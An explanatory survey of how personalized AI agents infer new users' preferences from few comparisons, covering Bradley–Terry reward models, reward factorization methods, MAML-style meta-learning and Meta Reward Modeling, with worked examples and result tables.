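# How personalized AI agents infer preferences for new users and new tasks from little evidence

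## What it means to generalise preferences to new users and new tasks

A personalized AI agent adapts what it says and does to one particular user. Most such agents now run on a large language model, and they can search, fill in forms, book and buy as well as answer questions. For example, suppose an assistant has seen a user choose three flights. Each time, the user took the cheapest flight, though it was slower than the others and had a stop. All three happened to leave in the evening. The user now asks the assistant to book a hotel, without saying what kind. The assistant has to infer the user's hotel preferences from those three flight choices alone.

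### What makes an agent personalized

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, describe an agent by its policy, the rule that picks its next action. An ordinary agent has a policy π(a | s, h): the probability of taking action a, given the state s of the outside world (the request, the search results) and the agent's internal state h (retrieved memory, reasoning so far). A personalized agent has one more input:

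π(a | s, h, p̂ᵤ), where p̂ᵤ = p(Dᵤ)

Dᵤ is the data the agent has on user u, and p̂ᵤ is the agent's estimate of that user's preferences from that data. The data can be any preference evidence, meaning anything that bears on what the user wants, such as comparisons, past choices, corrections or answers to questions. The agent's action can be a sentence, a step in a plan or a call to a booking tool, and its outcome adds data for the next estimate.

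A chatbot that learns a user's taste for short, informal answers also has an estimate of this kind, but it affects only the wording of replies. An agent's estimate also affects what it buys. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between competence and personalization, using a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and one invented owner. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required operations (such as making a reservation) but 69.4% of those for choices that depend on the user (such as the right restaurant or time). It got everything right in 47.7% of tasks.

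### Three problems that share a name

Xu and colleagues' survey describes generalisation as a problem of sparse data along two dimensions, new users and new domains. Agents have little or no history with new users, so they cannot reliably infer those users' preferences. In new domains (subject areas or kinds of task), preferences carry over only in part. But new domains raise two separate questions, so there are three problems in all, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

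An agent may have to predict what a new user wants in a familiar task, as when an assistant that has booked flights for thousands of people books one for somebody else. A new user is someone absent from training about whom the agent has no evidence or only a few examples, and serving that person is called cold start. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls predicting a new user's preferences inter-user generalisation. It contrasts this with intra-user generalisation, the easier task of predicting new choices by people who already supplied training data. The paper also derives a bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error on the whole population. This bound shrinks to zero as more people are added, but stays above zero if a fixed group just supplies more comparisons.

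In the flight-to-hotel case, an agent carries a known user's preferences into a new task. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the review histories of real Amazon customers, asking language models to predict how a customer would rate Home & Kitchen products. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 0.43 stars with no history and 0.30 stars with the customer's Electronics reviews. Using book reviews instead left many of the measures about the same as with no history. The paper's explanation is that gadgets and kitchenware share attributes, such as brand and durability, that novels lack.

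A model can learn to infer preferences in one task and use that skill in another. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to book flights for simulated users (programs that stand in for people), then tested them on hotels. The training raised the hotel accuracy of one small model, Gemma 2 9B, from 37% to 66%. In each hotel test, the model inferred the user's preferences only from the hotels that user chose over several rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user's flight choices predict their hotel choices.

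### How evidence and actions differ between tasks

In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A hotel has a distance to downtown, a price, a rating and amenities. Only price appears in both lists. Suppose the assistant has learned to score flights for our user by subtracting one point per $100 and half a point per stop. Hotels have no stops, so it can't use the stop penalty to score them. The price penalty still applies, but it may be the wrong size, since someone who accepts a cheap seat for three hours may still want a good bed for the night.

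The action space, the set of things an agent can do in a task, changes too. In the flight task, the assistant picks one of three listed options. Ning and colleagues' phone agents can tap, type, swipe and ask the user questions, and their evidence is a log of 3,051 past events on the phone rather than a series of choices. In 26.9% of the tasks, the agent must use a preference from one app to make a decision in another.

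Some of the missing information is also not a preference. An agent asked to book the usual restaurant can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask for tonight's party size because the history doesn't contain it. Similarly, it has to ask for the dates of a hotel stay, however well it understands the user's taste.

### From comparisons to scores

Much of the work in this area starts from pairwise comparisons: a user sees two options and says which is better. People find that easier than giving marks out of ten, but an agent needs a number it can maximise. A reward model supplies one. It is a function r(x, y) that scores a response or action y, in a situation x, by how much the user is expected to like it. To connect scores with observed choices, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, follow common practice and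 use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If one flight scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1 and the model gives a 73% chance that the user takes the higher-scoring flight. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

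### Why one shared model fails opposed users

The standard way to train language models on human feedback is to fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple case where this goes wrong, in which user A likes formal replies and user B likes casual ones. If A picks the formal reply 90% of the time and B picks it 10% of the time, a reward model fitted to A alone would score the formal reply about 2.2 higher than the casual one, and a model fitted to B alone would score it about 2.2 lower. A model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from both users would match neither user's preference, because the formal reply wins half of the pooled comparisons and the two replies therefore get the same score.

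Whichever reply the agent then sends, it matches the user's choice half the time on average. If the agent knew which user it was serving, it would match 90% of the time. Barreto and colleagues prove more generally that choosing after learning who the user is never does worse on average than choosing before. In their example, people split 51–49 between two replies. A shared model either disappoints 49% of them every time or, if it alternates between the replies in proportion to their support, disappoints everyone about half the time. A single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a split between users. It treats the disagreement as noise around one agreed ranking, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out.

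A prediction that treats every user alike is a population average. Personalization must beat this baseline, which can be hard. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a post on the flight experiments, notes that untrained models often predict as if everyone wants the cheapest option. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, such models did well from the start but did not improve, probably because most people prefer cheaper flights. Our assistant could have predicted all three of its user's flights that way without learning anything about the user.

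Differences between real users may be harder for a model to learn than the formal-and-casual example suggests. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, first simulated users who took opposite sides on 37% of the response pairs. A single set of scores shared by all users correctly predicted 52% of their held-out choices, close to chance, while each user's own scores predicted 91%. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot replies, the same method found no reliable gain over the population's scores. Lack of data does not fully explain this, because the method recovered a strong artificial preference that the researchers added to the PRISM data. The researchers acknowledge that real differences may be weaker than the artificial ones, or take a form the method cannot represent.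 Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a personalized model will outperform a population-wide one just because people disagree.

### Why a separate model per user overfits

An alternative, training a separate reward model for each person, usually takes thousands of comparisons per user, which people do not supply. One January 2024 collection held 240,000 votes on language models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

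With so few examples, a model overfits, matching the examples but failing on the next case. The three flights were all cheap, slow, one-stop and in the evening, so a model that rewards low prices fits them perfectly, but so does one that rewards evening departures or stops. A model trained separately for this user would learn one of these preferences almost by chance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model per user took about 25 times as much data as their own method, which describes each person by a few weights over shared components. Even a modest personal adjustment can overfit. Eldagla and colleagues kept the population's scores and fitted only a new user's deviation from them, but with five comparisons this made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than no adjustment.

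To detect overfitting, researchers split each user's examples into a support set, which contains the few examples the model uses to adapt, and a query set, which contains held-out examples that test the adapted model. With fifteen comparisons from one user, they might put ten in the support set and five in the query set. If the model gets all ten support comparisons right but only two of the five query comparisons, it has memorised the ten. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same split during training, where it also uses the query results to improve the starting point that all users share.

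### What three flights support

An agent can also consider several explanations for a traveller's flight choices and give each a probability. The probabilities before it sees any evidence are called the prior, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose there are two kinds of traveller, thrifty ones who take the cheapest flight 80% of the time and hurried ones who take it 20% of the time, and the prior is 50% for each. Bayes' rule multiplies each kind's probability by the chance that a traveller of that kind would make the observed choice, then rescales the results to total 1. If the traveller takes the cheapest flight once, the probability that they are thrifty rises from 50% to 80%. That posterior becomes the prior for the next choice, so taking the cheapest flight a second time raises the probability to 94%, and a third time to 98%.

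The 98% figure depends on there being only two kinds of traveller. There might also be a third kind who likes to fly in the evening and would have taken each of these flights 80% of the time too. With a prior of one third for each kind, the same three choices leave thrifty and evening travellers at just under 50% each. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the next evening flight, but it matters a good deal for the hotel, because a liking for evening flights has no bearing on room prices. If thrifty travellers take the cheaper of two hotels 80% of the time, hurried ones 20% and evening travellers 50%, the chance that this user wants the cheaper hotel is about 65%, compared with 79% if there are only two kinds.

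An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If the three-kind picture is true, about 65% of users with this history will want the cheaper hotel, so an agent that reports 79% is overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that always reports the population's overall frequency is also calibrated but has not adapted to any individual user.

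### Three proposed remedies

Xu and colleagues name three promising directions for research on generalisation. They do not test them, and each addresses a different failure.

Few-shot learning and meta-learning are used when a new user has provided only a handful of examples. Meta-learning trains an agent on many small learning problems, here one per user, so that it can learn a new user's preferences from few examples. The agent starts from what earlier users had in common and uses the new user's comparisons only to learn how that user differs. This is meant to avoid the overfitting that comes from training a separate model for each user.

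Uncertainty-aware personalization aims to stop agents from acting on weak evidence as if it were strong. Language models are prone to this, and *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses the term *over-inference* for claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. An agent that tracks its uncertainty can behave differently when it is unsure. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sorts the evidence for a preference into established, uncertain and revised. The assistant can, for example, act on the preference, ask about it, check that it still holds or offer alternatives. At 65%, our assistant should probably show the user both hotels.

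An agent facing a new task can use a transferable preference abstraction, which is a description of what a user wants that is general enough to guide choices in other tasks. Knowing that a user takes one-stop flights doesn't help an agent choose a hotel, but knowing that the user accepts inconvenience to save money does, if it is true. *PACIFIC* (2026) offers some support for this approach, using personality traits as the abstraction. When a model saw preferences from other domains that shared a trait with the question, its accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5%, and mixing in unrelated preferences lowered it again. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) is less encouraging. Condensing a user's history into written instructions raised preference scores on new tasks, but it had no reliable advantage over giving the model the full history, and both methods carried the same risk of fabricated evidence in the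 answers. The benchmark covers only two users, so it is weak evidence of how often either result would hold.

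## Describing a new user as a mix of shared preference components

Reward factorization is a compromise between one reward model for everybody and a separate one for each person. It assumes that people care about the same few qualities and differ in how much weight they put on each. A user's score for a reply, a flight or any other option is then a weighted sum:

rᵤ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵤₖ φₖ(x, y), with k running from 1 to K

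Each φₖ is a component, a function that scores option y in situation x on one quality, such as brevity. All users share the components, but each user u has their own K weights wᵤₖ. A reward model can have billions of parameters, but an agent that already has six components needs only six weights to describe a new user.

Recommender systems used this idea before language models did. They start from a mostly empty table of users and items, and fill it in by assuming that every user's row is a mix of a few shared patterns. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the items are now prompts paired with replies, and there are far too many possible replies to learn a separate entry for each. The shared components therefore have to be functions that can score text nobody has rated before.

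### Learning the components, then the weights

The first stage uses comparisons from many people, each labelled with an anonymous ID for the person who made it. Training fits the components and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model. The IDs matter because features learned from pooled data seem to miss much of what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pooled comparisons and refitted only its last layer to each new user. With ten comparisons per user, this did no better than not adapting at all.

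Training at this stage can settle on different solutions depending on its starting values, because the score multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the components.

The second stage is much easier. When a new user arrives, the agent freezes the components and fits only the weights to that user's comparisons. The frozen components determine how the two options in each comparison differ, so fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The problem is convex, which means the fit cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

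The agent can then write several candidate replies and send the one with the highest personal score. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, these replies beat those chosen by a population-wide reward model, and won more often as the number of candidates rose towards 40.

### A worked example with two components

Suppose the components are brevity, with weight w, and formality, with weight 1 − w. The user chooses a reply that scores 2 points higher on brevity and 1 point lower on formality than the alternative. Its overall score advantage is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. If the user always takes the higher-scoring reply, this advantage must be positive, so w is above 1/3.

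Next, the user rejects a reply that is 1 point better on brevity and 2 points worse on formality. Its advantage is w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2, which must be negative, so w is below 2/3. Together, the two answers seem to place w between 1/3 and 2/3.

Real users are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user with w = 1/2 has a 62% chance of giving each of these answers, and gives both 39% of the time. A user who cares only about formality (w = 0) or only about brevity still gives both 24% of the time. If every value of w was equally likely beforehand, the two answers raise the probability that w lies between 1/3 and 2/3 from 33% to only 38%. Twenty answers, ten matching each of these two, would raise it to about 72%.

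The amount of noise depends on the size of the score differences. If they were all ten times as large, the original two answers would be enough for 86%. Some versions of the method don't require the weights to sum to 1, so fitting them can also show how consistent a user is, because larger weights mean more predictable choices.

### Four versions of the method

Barreto and colleagues call their components reward features. They note that two other groups proposed the same architecture at about the same time: Bose and colleagues, who called it LoRe, and Shenfeld and colleagues, who called it PReF. The three versions differ mainly in how they find the components.

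PReF starts from a table of training choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. Singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of a table, gives starting values for the weights and components. Training then refines both, with a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the decomposition or the penalty, results varied more between training runs. For a new user, PReF asks questions chosen to be informative, then estimates the user's weights from the answers using logistic regression with the same kind of penalty.

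To learn reward features, Barreto and colleagues took a language model with two billion parameters, replaced its last layer with one output per component, and trained the whole network together with the raters' weights. They estimated a new user's weights by logistic regression on whatever comparisons were available.

LoRe trains far less. It leaves an existing reward model unchanged and learns only a linear map from the model's internal representation of a reply, which is 4,096 numbers, to the components. Each user's component weights, including a new user's, cannot be negative and must sum to 1, as in the worked example. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, keeps the weighted sum but also learns the starting weights for fitting each new user.

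*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user by resemblance to a few typical users. It learns K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the replies, and places each user at a weighted average of them. The closer a reply is to the user's point, the better it suits that user. This can represent a taste for medium-length replies, whereas a fixed weight on length always favours either the longest or the shortest. A second version of PAL mixes K scoring functions instead of K points, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted sum. For a new user, both versions fit only the K weights and hold everything else fixed.

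### Simulated users and real people

Two datasets recur in tests of these methods. The first, from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, eight replies to each from strong models of the time, and scores for every reply from ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preferences are a weighted average of the ten scores. Researchers can vary the weights to create as many users as they like and control how much those users disagree.

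PersonalLLM builds its simulated users as mixtures of ten components, so success on it shows that a method can recover this structure where it exists, but not that real preferences have it. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people.

The second dataset, PRISM, comes from real people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. The researchers sought out controversial and value-laden subjects and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

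PRISM is hard to factorize because its participants judged different replies and each made only a few comparisons. PReF requires several people's choices on the same pair of replies, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to generate 50 extra judgments per prompt. Their PRISM results therefore depend partly on simulated preferences too.

### How many comparisons a new user has to make

The table gives the main results for new users. "Average" is the population average's accuracy on the same test.

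| Method | New users | Comparisons from each | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated, each with two of 14 traits | 5, 10 or 20 | Beat the unpersonalized reply 77%, 83% or 85% of the time |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Beat GPT-4o's default reply 67% of the time |
| Reward features, Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated | 10 | Predicted about 70% of choices |
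| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated, from PersonalLLM | 9 | Predicted 93.3% (average: 86.4%) |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 20 annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | Predicted 66.2% (average: 60.0%) |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 643 people from PRISM | About 4 | Predicted 71.0% (average: 61.0%) |
| PAL, Chen and colleagues | Simulated, preferring either long or short summaries | 10 | Predicted 91.6% (average: 55.4%) |

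The two highest accuracies come from easy tests. In the PersonalLLM test, each pair contained a user's favourite and least favourite of eight replies. PAL's users differed only in whether they wanted long or short summaries, so the ten comparisons only had to show which length a user preferred. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users were more varied, because each either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a reply, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 combinations of preferences. About 30 comparisons were enough for the model to adapt well, and more helped only slightly.

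Results for real people are weaker and less certain. LoRe's lead on the Reddit summaries was 6.2 percentage points when each training user supplied 100 comparisons, but only 2.4 points when each supplied 150, because the population-wide model had improved. Its ten-point lead on PRISM is large for about four comparisons per person, but two other results count against it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* repeated the comparison with a different underlying model and found LoRe no better than the population average on new PRISM users. Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable gain from personalization on PRISM.

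The volunteers' choices are the most direct evidence that people like the resulting replies. They made 30 choices without knowing that the first 15 trained the system and the last 15 tested it. Although PReF had learned its components entirely from simulated users, the volunteers preferred its replies to GPT-4o's default replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77% for the win rate. Because PReF wasn't compared with replies tuned to the average volunteer, some of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked.

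None of the four papers proves that a particular number of comparisons is enough to estimate a new user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues define a region that contains the user's true weights with a chosen probability and use it to pick questions, but the theoretical width of the version they can compute grows exponentially with the number of components. Barreto and colleagues' bound concerns the training data. For a fixed number of comparisons, it is tightest when each comes from a different rater. In practice, a factorized model needs more than one comparison per rater, because a single comparison leaves the rater's K weights almost undetermined.

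Chen and colleagues come closest to an answer. They consider a simplified PAL with a linear map, trained on N users who each make m comparisons between randomly drawn options. If D is the length of the vector that represents a reply, the extra error for new users, compared with a model that knows their weights, is at most of the order of:

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

The first term is the error from learning the shared parts, and it falls as more people join the training data. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, it becomes small only when there are well over a million training users. The second term is the error from fitting the new user, who also makes m comparisons. It depends on the number of prototypes, K, but not on the vector length, D, so a user needs about twice as many comparisons if there are twice as many prototypes. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it does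 not establish whether ten comparisons are enough.

### Preferences that the components cannot express

Factorization can describe a user only as a mixture of the components it has. Suppose the user in the worked example doesn't care about brevity or formality and just wants replies that cite sources. If the replies with sources are longer in the first few comparisons, the fit gives brevity a low weight. Its predictions then look accurate until a comparison pairs a short reply that cites sources with a long one that doesn't. Further comparisons can correct the weight on brevity, but no value of w can represent a preference for cited sources.

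Limits on the weights rule out more users. Someone who likes brevity and dislikes formality, with weights of 1 and −1, has a 73% chance of choosing a reply that scores 1 point lower on brevity and 2 points lower on formality. If the weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, the predicted chance is at most 27%. PReF and reward features allow negative weights, but LoRe does not. It can represent this person only if it has learned a component that rewards informality, which requires training data from people who like informal replies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in PAL. Once trained, it will not generalise to users who cannot be described as an average of its prototypes.

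Adding components lets the method represent more users, but each one adds another weight to estimate. With 40 comparisons per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six components.

Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on users who need not be mixtures of the training users. They treated PersonalLLM's ten reward models as ten people and held out each in turn, training on the other nine and using 50 comparisons to adapt to the one held out. They did the same with eight reward models on another dataset. In most cases, reward features matched or beat the population-wide model. This is encouraging, but each reward model already averages over many people, so an individual with unusual tastes would be a harder test.

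### Components outside their training domain

A user's weights have meaning only in combination with the components they multiply. A network trained on chatbot replies can still produce a number for the text of a hotel listing, but its training doesn't connect that number to what guests want. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes its components as learning domain-specific patterns.

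Learned components may not match qualities that a person could name. In the worked example, we could replace brevity and formality with their sum and their difference, and change the weights from w and 1 − w to 1/2 and w − 1/2. Every score would stay the same, so comparisons cannot show which pair of components is right. The choice of pair doesn't affect predictions about replies, but it matters when an agent looks for the same quality in a hotel. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of PReF's components from the replies that scored highest and lowest on it, which produced recognisable labels such as informal versus formal. But those components were learned from simulated users whom the researchers had given preferences for such traits.

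The experiments include only modest changes of domain. Barreto and colleagues' 40 candidate replies came from different language models than the training replies, but the task was still to choose a chatbot reply. PAL also worked on images, but Chen and colleagues trained it separately on image comparisons.

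## Learning a starting point that adapts in a few steps

Fitting a new user's weights to completion is likely to overfit when there are only a handful of comparisons. Gradient-based meta-learning therefore takes just one or a few small steps from a starting point that it learns from earlier users. The starting point affects the result because the fit stops early. The problem is convex, so a complete fit would end in the same place from any starting point.

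### The two loops of MAML

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces its error fastest. In personalization, each training user is a separate task with a support set and a query set.

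The inner loop adapts the model to one user. It takes the shared starting parameters θ and makes a step on user u's support set:

θᵤ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set of u)

L is the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size.

The outer loop measures the loss of each adapted model on that user's query set, then moves the starting point so that the total would have been lower:

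θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵤ L(θᵤ; query set of u)

The training objective here is the loss after adaptation, so a starting point can predict badly for everyone and still be good if a single step from it leads to good predictions. Training a population average, by contrast, optimizes the parameters to predict well without adaptation. Because θᵤ depends on θ, the outer step has to differentiate through the inner one, which takes extra computation. Finn and colleagues tried an approximation that reduces the computation by skipping that differentiation.

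Training runs both loops. When a new user arrives, the agent runs only the inner one.

### One step on one weight

Suppose the model has one component, brevity, with weight w. A user picks a reply that scores 1 point higher on brevity than the alternative. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice a probability of σ(w), and a gradient step with learning rate α raises the weight by α(1 − σ(w)), so the weight changes more when the choice was less probable under the model.

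With a starting weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the model assigns the choice a probability of 62%. The update raises the weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.62), to about 0.69, and the model then assigns the next choice of this kind a probability of 67%.

Now suppose the training users mostly liked long replies, and the starting weight is −1. The same choice moves the weight further, to −0.63, but the model still gives the brief reply a 35% chance next time. It would take four such choices in total, with one step each, to raise that chance above 50%, compared with one choice from a starting weight of 0.

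In the outer loop, if the first user picks the brief reply again in the query set, a step of size 0.1 raises the start from 0.5 to 0.53. A second user who picks the long reply both times moves the start further in the other direction, because after one step from 0.5 the model still predicts the brief reply. Together the two users move the start to 0.48. If training users divide equally between these two kinds, the start drifts to 0, where one step is enough for the model to predict either kind's choice. If nine in ten prefer brief replies, the start settles above 0, and the model needs more evidence to adapt to the remaining tenth.

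### MeLU and the new users of recommender systems

Researchers applied this idea to recommender systems before they applied it to language models. *MeLU* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2019) treats each user as a task. Its network predicts a rating from facts about the user, such as age and occupation, and about the item, such as genre and director. The inner loop adapts only the last layers, which turn these facts into a rating.

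On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from one to five stars, MeLU's predictions for new users were off by 0.79 stars on average, against 1.07 for a conventional network with the same structure. One inner step produced nearly all the improvement, and taking five reduced the error by less than a further 0.01. Lee and colleagues also used the size of the inner step to choose which films a new user should rate first, reasoning that a rating that changes the model a lot carries a lot of information. In a trial with 84 people, those who rated films from this list rated half as many as those who rated popular films, but gave their recommendations a higher score, 4.29 out of 5 compared with 3.94.

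In *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?*, Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues (2023) questioned how much of the benefit came from meta-learning. A meta-learned model uses the new user's ratings in the support set, which an ordinary recommender usually doesn't see. When they gave ordinary recommenders the same ratings as an extra input and tuned them carefully, the ordinary models did about as well as the meta-learned ones across four datasets and several kinds of cold start. For new users and familiar items, one ordinary model, DropoutNet, beat MeLU on two of the four datasets, though a meta-learned model still came first on three. They also object to the computation and storage that meta-learning requires, since a service with billions of users would have to adapt a model for each of them and either store the results or repeat the work.

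### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, largely avoids that cost by applying the two loops to a weighted sum of shared components. The inner loop changes only the user's weights, in a single step from a shared start. The main experiments use two components, so each new user adds just two numbers. (FSPO, a related method, adapts the language model that writes the replies instead of a reward model.)

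The outer loop updates both the starting weights and the components, so training favours components for which one small step on the weights helps. Using more than two components brought no noticeable gain.

In ordinary MAML every training user's query loss counts equally, and the start comes to suit the majority. Meta Reward Modeling replaces the plain total with what it calls the Robust Personalization Objective, which multiplies each user's loss Lᵤ by a weight:

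σ((Lᵤ − τ) / γ)

The threshold τ separates the harder users in the current batch from the easier ones, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, each batch has two users, one of whom counts as hard, and γ is 0.5. If the two users' losses are 0.4 and 1.0 and the threshold lies halfway between, the easier user gets a weight of 0.35 and the harder user gets 0.65.

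The experiments used 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half served as training users and half as new users. In the Reddit data, each training user supplied 100 or 150 comparisons and each new user supplied 50. PRISM users had six conversations on average, half used for training or adaptation and half for testing. During training, only a tenth of each user's comparisons went into the support set, so the model learned to adapt from 10 or 15 comparisons per user in the Reddit data.

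The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Population average | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
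| Meta Reward Modeling, same reward model | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer reward model | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The last row uses a newer, better underlying model, so the row above it is the fairer comparison. There, the method leads the population average by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit. These gains are small, and the significance tests cover only the last row. LoRe scores below the population average on PRISM here, the third result that counts against the ten-point lead Bose and colleagues found.

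When the researchers removed meta-learning and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is worse than without personalization. More than half of the learned starting point's benefit therefore comes from avoiding the harm of fitting from scratch. Replacing the components with a single network lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and removing the robust objective lowered it by 0.4.

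An independent test found larger gains with artificial users. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Meta Reward Modeling on two small language models. On one set of users, constructed to judge replies by different qualities, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly, while a pooled model and most other personalized methods stayed near 50%. On a second set of artificial users, it beat the pooled model by only 1 to 4 points. Their own method beat Meta Reward Modeling by 2 to 6 points across three datasets. Like Meta Reward Modeling, it starts from shared parameters and trains on comparisons held back from adaptation, but it adapts whole matrices inside the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that adapting only a few weights over shared functions may be too restrictive for complex preferences.

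All these results are about predicting people's choices. *One Adapts to Any* did not test whether people prefer the replies of an agent that uses the adapted scores.

### The worst-served users

The robust objective is meant to help users whose low accuracy is hidden by the average. Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted 37.9% of choices for the tenth of new PRISM users on whom it did worst, and 53.2% for the worst half. Without the robust objective, these figures were 37.2% and 52.7%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between random divisions of the users, or smaller, so they are weak evidence that the objective helps these people. Removing meta-learning lowered accuracy for both groups by 1.8 points, the same as for users overall.

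The worst tenth's score of 37.9% is worse than guessing, but it could be due to chance rather than unusual tastes. The researchers could identify these users only from the test results, and each PRISM user's test came from about three conversations. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. On Reddit, the worst tenth is only two of the 20 new users.

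### The starting point as a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that MAML amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior learned from the training tasks. In linear regression the match is exact. A few steps from θ give the most probable parameters under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, and the size and number of the steps set the prior's width. In neural networks the match is looser, but stopping early still keeps the parameters near θ. Without that limit, training on the single choice in the worked example would keep increasing the weight indefinitely, because a larger weight always makes that choice more probable.

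A prior helps when it is roughly right. The user who likes brief replies did worse with a start of −1 than with a start of 0, which assumed nothing about brevity. So a learned start should help new users who resemble the training users, but can harm others. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives this some theoretical support by bounding MAML's error on a task absent from training. The bound depends on how much the new task's data distribution differs from those of the training tasks, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than deep networks have, and the actual error may be lower than the bound.

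The experiments with Meta Reward Modeling barely test whether a learned starting point adapts to users unlike those it was trained on. On PRISM, the method scored 64.8% for training users and 64.9% for new ones, but the two groups were random halves of the same pool, so they should be alike. A harder test would train on people from some of PRISM's 75 countries and adapt to people from the others.

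Training can also improve a shared start without teaching the model to adapt. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, found this in a method that treats users as tasks but learns a shared prompt instead of starting weights. The prompt tells a language model how to summarise any user's history, and an automatic search looks for better wording. When the researchers repeated the search with the histories swapped, so that each summary described somebody else, the score that guided the search hardly changed. On two tasks with 200 new users each, the resulting prompt did no better than the original handwritten one.

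The same swap would be a good check on Meta Reward Modeling. If the method kept its lead over the population average when each new user received another person's comparisons, the lead would have to come from better versions of the parts shared across users. The published ablations do not include this control. Accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more comparisons, which is some indirect evidence of real adaptation.

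### Atypical users and noisy ones

The robust objective changes which training users shape the prior. If most of them like short replies and a few like long ones, it moves the starting point towards the few and makes the components more likely to represent what they care about. It can't do this for kinds of users missing from the training data, because they contribute no loss to the objective.

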